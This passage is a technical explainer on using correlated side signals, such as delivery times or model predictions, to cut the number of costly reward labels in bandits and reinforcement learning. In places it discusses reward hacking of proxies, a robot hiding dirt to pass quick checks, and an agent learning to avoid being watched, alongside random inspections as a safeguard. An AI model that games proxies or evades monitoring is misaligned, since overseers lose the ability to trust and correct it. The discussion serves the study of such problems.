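# Using cheap side signals to reduce the number of costly reward observations in reinforcement learning

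## Why rewards are costly to observe and how a correlated signal can help

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total reward. The usual formulation assumes that a reward follows every action, but in many applications it doesn't. The quantity the designer cares about may need an expert to assess it, take years to arrive, or come back from only a small share of the people concerned. Often, though, a cheaper measurement correlated with the reward is available in bulk, and a designer who uses it well can learn the reward from fewer costly observations.

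*Exploiting Correlated Auxiliary Feedback in Parameterized Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an online food-delivery platform that tries to recommend the best restaurants. The actions are the restaurants, the reward is the customer's rating of the order, and the platform also records how long delivery took. In the paper, customers rate every order, but suppose they rated only about one in a hundred. The rating is the true reward, the quantity the designer wants to maximise but observes only at a cost, after a delay or on a fraction of occasions. Delivery time is a side signal, a cheaper measurement or prediction correlated with the true reward. An order for which the platform has both is a paired observation.

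The restaurant problem is close to being a bandit, a reinforcement learning problem in which each choice brings one reward and leaves no lasting change behind it. (The name comes from the one-armed bandit, the slot machine.) Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, set out the standard version. Each action has its own unknown mean reward, and in each round the agent picks an action and sees a reward that scatters randomly around that action's mean. The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best action throughout:

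regret after T rounds = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the mean reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the action chosen in round t. If the best restaurant in town averages 4.5 stars and the platform recommends one that averages 4.1, that recommendation adds 0.4 to the regret.

### The cost of acting and the cost of observing

Regret measures the reward lost by choosing a worse action. Recommending the 4.1-star restaurant loses 0.4 stars of satisfaction whether or not the customer rates the meal. Learning the rating is a separate burden, which may involve a voucher for filling in a survey, a follow-up call, or simply a wait. In other fields, this burden dominates. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give as examples expert curation to name cell types, patient follow-up and laboratory assays in clinical trials, and expert human judgement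 of language models' answers. Ji and colleagues mention trials that measure five-year survival, where the burden is mostly the wait.

Some side signals reduce the number of ratings a platform needs but not the number of orders. Delivery time is one example, because the platform must send customers to a restaurant to see how fast it delivers. A prediction from customers' past behaviour or a simulation result can reduce both, because the platform can get it without sending customers to a restaurant that may be bad.

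What connects the two costs is noise. A common rule for bandits, the upper confidence bound or UCB algorithm, has the agent choose whichever action has the largest value of

average reward so far + σ √(2 log t / n)

where t is the current round, n is the number of rewards that the agent has seen from that action, and σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With few ratings it stays large, and the agent goes on recommending mediocre restaurants because it cannot yet rule out that they are excellent. Anything that makes the average more precise without further ratings shrinks the bonus, and so it can reduce the regret along with the bill for surveys.

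### Substitution and correction

A designer can use a side signal in two ways, substitution and correction. In substitution, the designer treats the signal as if it were the reward. The platform would convert delivery times into predicted ratings, average the predictions for each restaurant, and recommend the restaurant with the highest average. A side signal that stands in for the true reward, wholly or in part, is called a proxy. In correction, the platform still estimates the rating itself, and uses delivery times only to cancel some of the random error in the average of its few ratings.

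The difference matters because an estimate can be wrong through variance, which comes from having finitely many observations and shrinks as more are collected, or through bias, which remains however much data the designer collects. Substitution removes nearly all the variance, since predictions are plentiful, but takes on any bias in the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls this the imputation approach and warns that its conclusions may be invalid because of that bias. Chen and colleagues note that scientists who analyse predicted labels as if they were observations find nonexistent effects more often than their significance tests allow.

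In a bandit, the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, so a bias that is the same for every restaurant would do no harm. But Ji and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect the signal to preserve that ranking in most applications. People run bandit experiments largely to test new actions, and a model trained on old data has to extrapolate to them. The paper's extreme case is a model that uses only the customer's characteristics to predict ratings under the platform's previous policy. Its predictions are the same for every restaurant, so substituting them for ratings is useless for ranking restaurants. Yet some customers are easier to please than others, so the predictions may well correlate with individual ratings, and correction can exploit that correlation.

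### The corrected estimate

Suppose the platform has 100 rated orders from one restaurant, which took 38 minutes on average to arrive, and 10,000 unrated orders from the same restaurant, which took 36 minutes on average. If customers dislike waiting, the average rating is probably a little too low, because the rated orders happened to be slower than usual. If ratings tend to be 0.05 stars lower for each extra minute, it makes sense to add about 0.1 stars to the average.

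To write this generally, let R be the mean of the n true rewards, P the mean of the side signal on those same n paired occasions, and U the mean of the signal on N further occasions without a true reward. The corrected estimate is

estimate = R − λ(P − U)

with a weight λ that the designer chooses. In the example λ is −0.05 stars per minute. If the paired and unpaired occasions come from the same population, P and U have the same expected value, so the bracket averages out to zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however badly the signal predicts the reward. A wrong weight costs precision and nothing else.

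The best weight is the one that minimises the variance. Write σ² for the variance of a single true reward, τ² for the variance of a single signal, and ρ for the correlation between them. R has variance σ²/n, P has variance τ²/n and U has variance τ²/N. R and P come from the same orders and have covariance ρστ/n, while U comes from different orders and is independent of both. Adding up gives

variance = σ²/n − 2λρστ/n + λ²τ²(1/n + 1/N)

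This is a quadratic in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = (ρσ/τ) × N/(n + N)

The first factor is the slope from an ordinary regression of reward on signal, here stars per minute. The second shrinks the weight when N is small, because U is then noisy itself. Putting λ* back into the variance takes off ρ²σ²N/(n(n + N)), and since N/(n(n + N)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + N), the result is

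variance at the best weight = σ² [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N) ]

The signal predicts a share ρ² of the reward's noise, and the platform can average that share over all n + N orders. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², is visible only in the true rewards, so the platform has to average it over n. Ji and colleagues prove for Gaussian data that the estimation error splits into two independent parts matching these shares, with the second slightly inflated because the platform has to estimate the weight. The formula depends only on ρ², so a negative correlation, like the one between minutes and stars, is as useful as an equally strong positive one.

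Statisticians call such a signal a control variate, a correlated quantity whose known or well-estimated mean lets it cancel part of the noise in an estimate. In the classical version, the signal's mean is known exactly, as if N were infinite, and the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Verma and colleagues start from that version. When the signal is a machine-learning model's prediction, the method is called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced. Their original estimate of a mean fixes λ at 1, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added the adjustable weight in *PPI++*. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians already had both formulas. With λ = 1, the formula is the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and with a fitted weight it is the generalised regression estimator.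 The central result is therefore not new, and people using it for machine learning can draw on about fifty years of work on when it works well.

Chen and colleagues add that this estimator leaves little room for improvement. When the expected reward is a linear function of the signal, as it must be if both take only two values, no asymptotically unbiased estimator that uses the same signal has a lower variance. If the relationship is curved, fitting a curve instead of a straight line can reduce the variance further.

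### What a hundred labels are worth

Suppose σ² = 1, with n = 100 true rewards (labels) and N = 10,000 further signals. A restaurant where one customer in a hundred leaves a rating is in roughly this position. Without the signal, the variance of the average is 1/100. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 0.36/100 + 0.64/10,100, or about 0.00366. An ordinary average would need 273 labels to be that precise. The table gives the same conversion for other correlations and other amounts of signal-only data. Its last column shows the result when the designer fixes the weight at 1 and the signal also has variance 1.

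| Correlation ρ | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N unlimited | N = 10,000, weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 | 133 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 239 | 273 | 278 | 244 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 505 | 526 | 476 |

The gains rise steeply with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, which many applied researchers would welcome, 100 labels with the side signal are as informative as 110 without it. At 0.5 they are as informative as 133, and at about 0.71 as informative as 200. Chen and colleagues give the rule of thumb that when N is much larger than n, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly ρ², so a signal that explains half the variance of the reward halves the number of labels needed.

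More cheap data cannot make up for a weak signal, because 100 labels are never worth more than 100/(1 − ρ²), however large N grows. At each correlation in the table, the first thousand signals bring more than half of the possible gain. Whether extra signals are worth buying depends on their price relative to labels. At a correlation of 0.8, 10,000 signals replace about 173 labels, so they are worth buying if a signal costs less than about 1/58 as much as a label. At 0.3, they replace about ten labels, so a signal has to cost less than about a thousandth as much as a label. Automatic records, such as delivery times, and model predictions are often that cheap. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) similarly argues that in opinion research, modest accuracy on individual respondents can still be useful if predictions are cheap, there are many people to predict for,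 and each real answer is expensive.

The last column shows that at a correlation of 0.3, a weight of 1 adds more noise than it removes, so the platform would do better to ignore the delivery times. If the designer knows the best weight, using it never does worse than ignoring the signal. In practice, the designer has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which makes the result somewhat less precise. For Gaussian data, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in *No Free Lunch* that the signal helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.1 at n = 100.

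Substituting predictions for labels limits accuracy if the predictions are biased. If the platform has 10,000 predicted ratings with variance 1 that are on average 0.1 stars too high, the mean squared error of their average is the squared bias plus the variance, 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101. An average of about 99 labels would be equally accurate, and the platform already had 100. A million predictions would match just under 100 labels, and no number of predictions would match more than 100. The corrected estimate, by contrast, keeps improving as labels are added. With 1,000 labels and a correlation of 0.8, it is as accurate as an ordinary average of about 2,390 labels, while the substituted estimate still matches only 99.

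This comparison depends on the assumed bias of 0.1, and substitution can do better if the bias is smaller. With a bias of 0.05, the 10,000 predictions are equivalent to about 385 labels, more than the 273 that correction achieves at a correlation of 0.8. The two methods break even at a bias of about 0.06. However, the platform does not know the bias and can estimate it only from paired observations. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, 100 pairs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.063, which is too large to distinguish a harmless bias of 0.03 from a damaging one of 0.1. Estimators that deliberately accept some bias in return for lower variance have the same problem.

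For an agent that has to choose between actions, the relevant quantity is the difference between two means. Suppose that two restaurants differ by 0.2 stars, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and that the platform wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard calculation, which Chen and colleagues extend to predictions, calls for about 390 ratings per restaurant. With plentiful signals and a correlation of 0.8 within each restaurant, about 140 are enough. The UCB bonus shrinks in proportion to the standard error. After 100,000 rounds, a restaurant with 100 ratings would carry a bonus of about 0.48 stars, and an estimate with the variance of 273 ratings would bring it down to about 0.29. (This ignores the extra allowance that a careful algorithm makes for not knowing ρ and σ in advance.)

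### Pairing, assumptions and a changing policy

These savings depend on conditions that fail in different ways in different applications. Useful questions about any method that uses a side signal are what is paired, what the method assumes about the signal, and what happens when the policy changes.

The correction requires paired data, because the designer can estimate the correlation, the weight and the bias only from occasions that have both the signal and the true reward. If the signals all come from last year's records and the rewards all come from this year's experiment, the designer can't estimate any of them. Ji and colleagues describe an earlier method for that situation, which relies on a known upper limit on the gap between the old and new means. If the limit is set too high, the method does no better than ignoring the old data.

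The level at which the pairing happens also matters. Suppose a model's predictions run 0.3 stars too high for a burger bar and 0.1 too low for a noodle shop. If the platform pools all its rated orders to compute one correction, both estimates move by the same amount, and the difference between them stays wrong by 0.4 stars. Mozer derives this bias for treatment and control groups in an experiment and shows that it does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting more does not reduce it. The remedy is a separate correction for each action, but n then counts only the labels for a single restaurant. A hundred ratings spread evenly over ten restaurants give ten pairs each, which is too few to estimate a weight well.

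Correction does not require the signal to be accurate, but it does require the paired and unpaired occasions to come from the same population, which prediction-powered inference assumes in its basic form. Voluntary ratings may not meet this requirement. If annoyed customers rate more often than contented ones, the average rating is biased before any signal is used. Delivery times can correct at most the part of this bias that slow deliveries explain, not the part that comes from customers who were annoyed by the food. A better design is for the platform to pick orders at random and pay those customers for a rating, which is one reason observing the reward costs money. Substitution requires much more of the signal, which must have the same mean as the reward for every action or at least put the actions in the same order.

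The third question is specific to reinforcement learning because an agent's estimate affects the population being estimated, which doesn't usually happen in a survey. Suppose the platform learns that a restaurant is good and sends it many more customers. The kitchen gets busy and deliveries slow from 36 minutes to 40. If the platform still uses last month's 10,000 delivery times as its cheap sample, the formula treats the extra four minutes as chance variation among the rated orders and adds about 0.2 stars to the estimate. But the slowdown is real, so this correction introduces a bias. With a correlation of −0.5 between minutes and stars, 100 ratings then give an estimate only about as accurate as 21 ratings would give if the platform ignored delivery times. Something similar can happen even if the restaurant doesn't change. Mozer gives the example of a language-model provider that updates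 its model without notice, so that one version scores the labelled cases and another scores the rest.

Fresh signals solve the problem where they are easy to collect, as delivery times are. They are harder to get when the signals come from years of archived records. The correlation between signal and reward may also shift, changing the best weight, so the platform needs some new paired observations even if the signals are free. Substitution is more vulnerable to such shifts than correction, because the agent's own choices drive the change. An agent that maximises a proxy moves towards actions for which the proxy overstates the true reward. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent's behaviour raises the proxy while the true reward stays flat or falls. Reward hacking cannot be detected from the proxy alone, because the proxy shows performance improving.

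## Agents that must pay to see their reward

An agent that works from a proxy needs to see the true reward now and then, and each look costs something. The question of when to look is easiest to study with no side signal at all. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an agent that makes two choices in every round. It picks an action, and it decides whether to pay a fixed query cost c to see the resulting reward. Rewards count towards its total whether or not it sees them. In a bandit, the regret becomes

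regret after T rounds = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ) + c·Qₜ)

where Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays in round t and 0 if it doesn't. For a food-delivery platform that has to buy its ratings, c is the price of one rating, converted into stars of customer satisfaction.

Suppose that two restaurants' average ratings differ by a small gap Δ and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Telling the restaurants apart takes roughly 1/Δ² ratings. In an ordinary bandit, each visit to the worse restaurant adds Δ to the regret, so finding the better one adds about 1/Δ, while never finding it can add TΔ over T rounds. The worst case is a gap of about 1/√T, which makes these two amounts equal and gives a regret of about √T. If every rating costs c, telling the restaurants apart costs about c/Δ², because the price of a rating doesn't shrink with the gap. The worst gap is then about (c/T)^(1/3), and the regret, including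 payments for ratings, is about c^(1/3) T^(2/3). With c = 1 and T = 10,000, that is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

The same calculation shows how much a side signal is worth. If the platform already knows each restaurant's mean signal, and the signal has a 0.8 correlation with the ratings, the corrected estimate needs only 36 per cent as many ratings for a given precision, which is equivalent to cutting the price of a rating from c to 0.36c. But worst-case regret scales with the cube root of the price, so it falls by only 29 per cent. The platform uses part of the saving to distinguish restaurants that were previously too close to be worth comparing.

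### Deciding when to stop asking

A query is worth making only if the answer might change a later choice. In a bandit, the agent should therefore make all its queries at the start and then stop for good. If it skips a query, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use an answer, so a query that isn't worth making now can't be worth making later.

The agent must still decide when to stop observing rewards. If each reward is either 0 or 1, it can in principle find the best time to stop by working backwards from the last round through every possible record of successes and failures. However, the number of records grows as T^(2K) for K actions and T rounds, so with six actions and 10,000 rounds there are about 10⁴⁸ records.

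Several simple rules for deciding when to pay the observation cost c fail. An agent that pays only when the next observation alone is worth more than c stops too early. For example, if two restaurants average 4.3 and 4.2 stars after 100 ratings each, no single rating can reverse their order, so the next one seems worthless even though another hundred might well reverse it. Optimistic rules such as UCB fail because paying to see a reward always looks worse by c than taking the same action without paying. Scoring each action separately also fails, because the choice between two actions can depend on the value of a third.

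Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best, and multiplies that number by c, the cost of one query. It keeps querying while the result is smaller than a tuning constant times the regret it expects from committing to the action that currently looks best. Suppose the agent has queried two actions 20 times each and their average rewards differ by 0.1. The paper's formula then gives nine queries, which cost 18 if c is 2 and 450 if c is 50. If committing now would lose an expected 0.01 per round over 10,000 remaining rounds, or 100 in total, an agent with a tuning constant of 1 keeps querying if c is 2 and stops if c is 50.

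In simulations with these two prices and 10,000 rounds, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across prices. Two of the alternatives ignored the price, and both sometimes did badly. One queried with probability 1/t in round t, and the other stopped querying once its bandit algorithm had settled on a single action.

When actions also change the state, an agent can save on queries by not paying to see rewards it will receive whatever it does. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching that position adds the same amount to every policy and isn't worth querying. Krueger and colleagues tested a method that estimates, separately for each state and action, how much knowing the reward would improve the policy. In a simulated corridor with a fork at the end, where only the last two states were worth querying, it beat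 methods that queried everything equally often. In a plain chain of ten states, it earned more reward than those methods but did worse overall because it spent too much on queries. At the higher query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain, probably because its initial beliefs were already optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution against treating these small experiments as a rigorous comparison.

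*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) treats the agent's beliefs about rewards as part of the state, so the agent plans what it will learn as well as where it will go. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) instead fixes the number of labels in advance. The designer may label the rewards of only B states and tries to choose the set that leads to the best final policy. The designer can practise by deploying policies and observing only their total return, not the individual rewards.

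### Careful judges and few judgements

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a closely related problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in an informal essay in 2016. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at a task), but its performance on all of them counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, develops the idea. The episodes with visible rewards may be chosen at random or by the agent. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if the agent saw its reward on every episode. Learning only from the episodes with visible rewards is always possible, but usually very slow. As a first test, the paper suggests showing the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

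The motivation is that good oversight takes a lot of time. Suppose a robot cleans an office, and its true reward is how satisfied the owner would be after inspecting the result for three hours. Inspecting 10,000 training episodes would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, while inspecting 100 would take about two months. A designer who needs a label for every episode must therefore use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the dirt. With a method that needs only 100 labels, the designer can use the full inspection. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on using human input economically, similarly favours training methods with more human interaction, which are practical only if the agent learns a lot from each piece of feedback.

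*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also argues that relying on cheap signals can give a robot a reason not to hide messes. A robot that is rarely inspected has to predict its reward from signals such as the owner's reaction to the room, and sweeping a mess under the rug makes those signals less informative. This works only if the inspector looks under the rug. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes the cost of frequent evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. Needing fewer labels removes much of the cost. It also helps with the difficulty if the judge can use the extra time to reach the right answer, but a judge who still can't find the flaw in a program after a week will give a wrong label even if few labels are needed.

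### Filling in the missing rewards

Most later work uses substitution rather than correction, filling in missing rewards with predicted ones. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can measure its reward in some settings, such as a laboratory, but not in the wider range of settings where it will work. The simplest approach is reward regression, which fits a model to the labelled rewards and uses it to predict rewards everywhere else.

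The paper's own method, S3G, first trains a policy in the labelled settings and treats its runs as demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot then practises in the unlabelled settings while the method alternates between adjusting a reward model and retraining the policy on it. Each adjustment makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, assuming that a run's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Each adjustment also uses the robot's latest attempts, so the reward model learns from the places the robot now visits.

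The table gives success rates in three simulated tasks over a wide range of conditions.

| Task | Trained in labelled settings only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward available everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In two of the three tasks, reward regression did worse than ignoring the unlabelled settings. In the obstacle task, the labelled obstacle had a height of 0.2 and the unlabelled one 0.5, so the model had to extrapolate. S3G did better with the same labels, but that doesn't show its predicted rewards were accurate. On the obstacle task it beat even training on the true reward, which Finn and colleagues attribute to the learnt reward giving the robot more guidance along the way.

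In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) started with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task of a simulated robot arm doing jobs such as putting an object in a box. They marked each frame as solved or unsolved in 16 to 47 successful episodes per task. A reward model trained on those frames alone sometimes gave policies no better than copying the demonstrations. To fix this, they added the unannotated episodes to the training data, with every frame labelled a failure. Some of these labels were wrong, but most were right because an episode ended 20 steps after the task was solved. The resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward, and eight times as many annotations made little difference. With 181 to 371 successful episodes, they could get similar results without marking when the success occurred.

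These counts leave out another 59 to 101 episodes per task that Konyushkova and colleagues annotated to choose between reward models. Including them brings the number of episodes annotated frame by frame to between 95 and 117 per task, still under 1.5 per cent of those recorded. The labels came from the simulator's own reward, so they contained none of the mistakes a human annotator would make.

The results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The main experiments used critic-regularised regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high predicted value. The researchers also tried D4PG, which searches directly for actions with high predicted value. D4PG reached reasonable scores in two of the four tasks with the true reward, but failed completely with a learnt one. The researchers suggest that imitation protected critic-regularised regression from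 errors in the reward model. If so, the reduction in labels depends on the policy staying close to recorded behaviour.

An agent that explores more freely can find states where the predicted reward is too high and return to them. If it does this in every episode and the designer inspects a random 10 per cent of episodes, the chance of missing the exploit falls below 1 per cent after 44 episodes. At an inspection rate of 1 per cent, this takes 459 episodes. Random inspections also supply fresh paired observations under the current policy, which the designer needs to compute the corrected estimate.

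Queries chosen for their expected usefulness offer less protection. The agent calculates usefulness from its own beliefs, so it assigns little value to a check where its reward model is confident but wrong. Stopping all queries early has a similar weakness, because it is optimal only if the rewards never change. Reserving part of the budget for random checks therefore makes sense, even if they seem wasteful.

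### Rewards that nobody can see

Random checks cannot help in places where checking is impossible. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in some rooms. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no negative feedback, but the spill is just as bad. The paper extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which actions change the state. It adds a monitor, a second process that determines when the agent sees its reward. In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty. The household robot may have to go to a room with a sensor or wait for the owner, and the sensor may be broken.

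The agent must not treat a missing reward as a reward of zero. If a robot receives a reward of −1 for a spill when its owner is watching, but records 0 for a spill when the owner is not, it learns to avoid the owner.

Optimism fails here for a different reason, which is that it can keep the agent from ever observing its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that has a cost. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button and never learns that the other is worth more.

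In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that gives the usual optimistic bonus to uncertain quantities but pessimistically assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it has never seen. To keep this pessimism from discouraging exploration, the algorithm sets aside some episodes for seeking out unseen rewards, and does so less often as training goes on. The authors prove an upper bound on the number of steps on which the agent does badly. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward.

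In one test, the agent moved around a grid with a treasure worth 1 and some squares with a reward of −10 that it could never observe. Even when switching on the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time, the algorithm learnt to reach the treasure and avoid those squares. An earlier algorithm kept visiting them because it never got evidence against its random initial guesses. The new algorithm did better than the earlier one in 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well in the other five. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps needed in the grid test by 30 per cent.

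Pessimism happened to be correct in that test because the hidden squares carried the worst possible reward. If one of them had held a larger treasure, the agent would never have found it. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the earlier algorithm can handle hidden rewards if its initial guesses are pessimistic, so part of the improvement comes from this pessimism rather than the rest of the design.

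In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) train a neural network to predict unseen rewards from similar states, rather than assuming the worst about every unseen state, which would make a robot useless in most homes. Their example is a robot that waters plants and gets feedback on only some of them. The agent reached near-optimal policies in some environments where an agent that treats every state separately could never be sure what to do. But this extrapolation can also lead to mistakes, such as a robot with feedback only on ferns giving a cactus as much water as a fern.

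To reduce this risk, they train several reward models, draw N of them at each step, and update the policy using the average of the k models that rate it lowest. If k equals N, the agent uses the average of all N predictions with no added caution, and a smaller k makes it more cautious. The method relies on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. If all the models have learnt from ferns and overestimate the reward for cacti, even the lowest prediction will be too high.

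## Customer ratings and delivery times in bandit algorithms

A side signal can reduce the number of true rewards an agent needs even when it sees a reward after every action, because the signal lets it recognise a poor action after fewer tries. In bandit algorithms that use this idea, the agent receives a second measurement with each reward. For example, a food delivery platform may record the delivery time along with the customer's rating. If the two together help it identify a mediocre restaurant sooner, it needs fewer ratings of that restaurant and fewer customers get a disappointing meal.

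The agent sees the delivery time only after choosing a restaurant, so it cannot use that time to make the choice for that order. In a contextual bandit, by contrast, the agent sees information such as a customer's profile before choosing, and this information can change which action is best.

### How an upper confidence bound ends exploration

The UCB algorithm scores each action by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward, and the agent chooses the action with the highest score. The bonus is large enough that an action's true mean rarely exceeds its score, so the highest score is almost always at least as high as the best action's true mean. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the reward lost in a round therefore almost never exceeds the width of the chosen action's confidence interval, the range of means consistent with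 the data.

This also determines how long a poor action survives. Suppose that its mean is Δ below the best, and write b for its bonus. Its average is rarely more than b above its true mean, so its score is rarely more than 2b above it. Once 2b is smaller than Δ, the best action has the higher score and the agent stops choosing the poor one. With the bonus σ√(2 log t / n), this happens after about

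n = 8σ² log t / Δ²

tries. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar figure, 6 log T / Δ², for a version with a slightly different bonus.

If a restaurant averages 0.4 stars less than the best one and its ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the platform sends it up to about 576 orders over 100,000 rounds, at a loss of about 230 stars. A side signal that has a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings cuts the variance to 36 per cent of its original value, which lowers these figures to about 207 orders and 83 stars. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is still about 524 orders.

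The benefit of a side signal looks smaller in the worst case. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) lists two standard upper bounds on UCB's regret over T rounds. For fixed gaps between actions, the first grows with log T / Δ for each poor action, where Δ is its gap from the best action. The second covers the least favourable gaps and grows with √(KT log T) for K actions. The first scales with the reward variance σ² and the second with σ, so a signal with correlation ρ to the reward multiplies the first by 1 − ρ² and the second by √(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.8, these factors are 0.36 and 0.6. The second factor is closer to 1 because the least favourable gap shrinks along with the noise. Both factors appear in the work on side signals, and they describe the same improvement in the estimates.

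### UCB-CV and the price of fitted weights

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates* (Verma and Hanawal, 2021) builds the corrected estimate into a UCB algorithm called UCB-CV. In one example, a platform assigns jobs to servers to find the fastest server. Job sizes vary, and their average is known from past records. If a server happens to get large jobs, its average time makes it look slower than it is, and the algorithm corrects for that. For each action, it computes R − λ(P − ω), where R is the average reward, P is the average signal on the same rounds, and ω is the signal's mean, which is assumed to be known. It fits the weight λ by regression separately for each action and refits it after every new observation.

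The fitted weight is itself noisy. If the rewards and the signals are jointly normal, the variance of the corrected average with q signals is

(n − 2)/(n − q − 2) × (1 − ρ²)σ²/n

where ρ² is now the share of the reward's variance that the signals explain together. Verma and Hanawal take this result from Barry Nelson's *Control Variate Remedies* (1990), a paper on simulation. With ten ratings and three signals, the first factor is 8/5, or 1.6. The three signals must then explain more than 37.5 per cent of the variance before they help at all. In general they must explain more than q/(n − 2), which for one signal is the same threshold that *No Free Lunch* found for predictions.

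| Ratings of one restaurant | Break-even with 1 signal | With 3 signals | With 5 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The platform can't tell from a small sample whether it has passed the threshold. With ten ratings, a regression on three signals unrelated to the reward will, on average, appear to explain a third of the reward's variance by fitting noise.

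The confidence bound adds a second penalty. The algorithm also has to estimate the variance, so it sets the bonus with Student's t-distribution, and each fitted weight uses up one degree of freedom. If the algorithm has tried ten actions three times each, the bonus in round 30 is about 286 standard errors with one signal and about 21 without it. After ten tries of each action, the bonuses are about 6.4 and 6.0 standard errors. The signal then has to explain roughly a quarter of the variance to narrow the bound, which is twice the minimum in the table. Both penalties shrink as observations accumulate, so they matter little for a restaurant that needs several hundred orders to rule out. They matter more when there are many actions and few tries of each.

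Verma and Hanawal prove that over T rounds the regret of UCB-CV is at most the sum, over all poor actions, of

4V²C(1 − ρ²)σ²/Δ + Δ(π²/3 + 1)

V is the t-distribution multiplier in the last round, and its square is at most about 3.7 log T in the paper's numerical checks. C combines the penalties for small samples and tends to 1. The second term accounts for rounds in which a confidence bound fails and for some rounding. The limit has the same form as that for ordinary UCB, with the variance multiplied by 1 − ρ², but according to the paper, a direct comparison is difficult because V has no simple formula.

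In the experiments, each of ten actions had a reward made up of two random components, one of which the algorithm saw as the signal. The components had equal variances, so the correlation between signal and reward was 0.71. Over 100 repetitions, UCB-CV had lower regret than the established algorithms UCB1, UCB-V and EUCBV. But those algorithms were designed for rewards within fixed limits, and the simulated rewards were normally distributed, so some of the advantage may come from UCB-CV's use of the t-distribution rather than the signal.

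In another test, the correlation varied from 0.5 to 0.71, and regret was lower at higher correlations. But reducing the noise in the unseen component, which raised the correlation, also cut the total variance of the reward from 4 to 2, so even an algorithm that ignored the signal would have had lower regret.

Star ratings aren't normally distributed, so the corrected average can be biased in small samples. One remedy is splitting, which corrects each reward with a weight fitted to all the others, so that a reward's own noise can't affect its weight. Another is jackknifing, which recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn. Both did well on the skewed gamma distribution, but the corrected average without either remedy did better on normal and log-normal rewards. The confidence intervals from splitting and jackknifing are only approximate in finite samples, so the regret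 guarantee no longer applies.

### Hybrid rewards for many actions

UCB-CV learns about each action separately, which is impractical if the platform recommends individual dishes from thousands of menus. In the setting of Verma and colleagues' restaurant example, every action has a list of features, x, such as price and cuisine. An unknown function f(x) gives the mean reward, and another function g(x) gives the mean signal. In the simplest case, f is a weighted sum of the features. The platform then learns from each order about every dish that shares a feature with the one ordered, and the number of dishes can even be infinite.

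The algorithm replaces each observed reward y with a hybrid reward

z = y − β(w − g(x))

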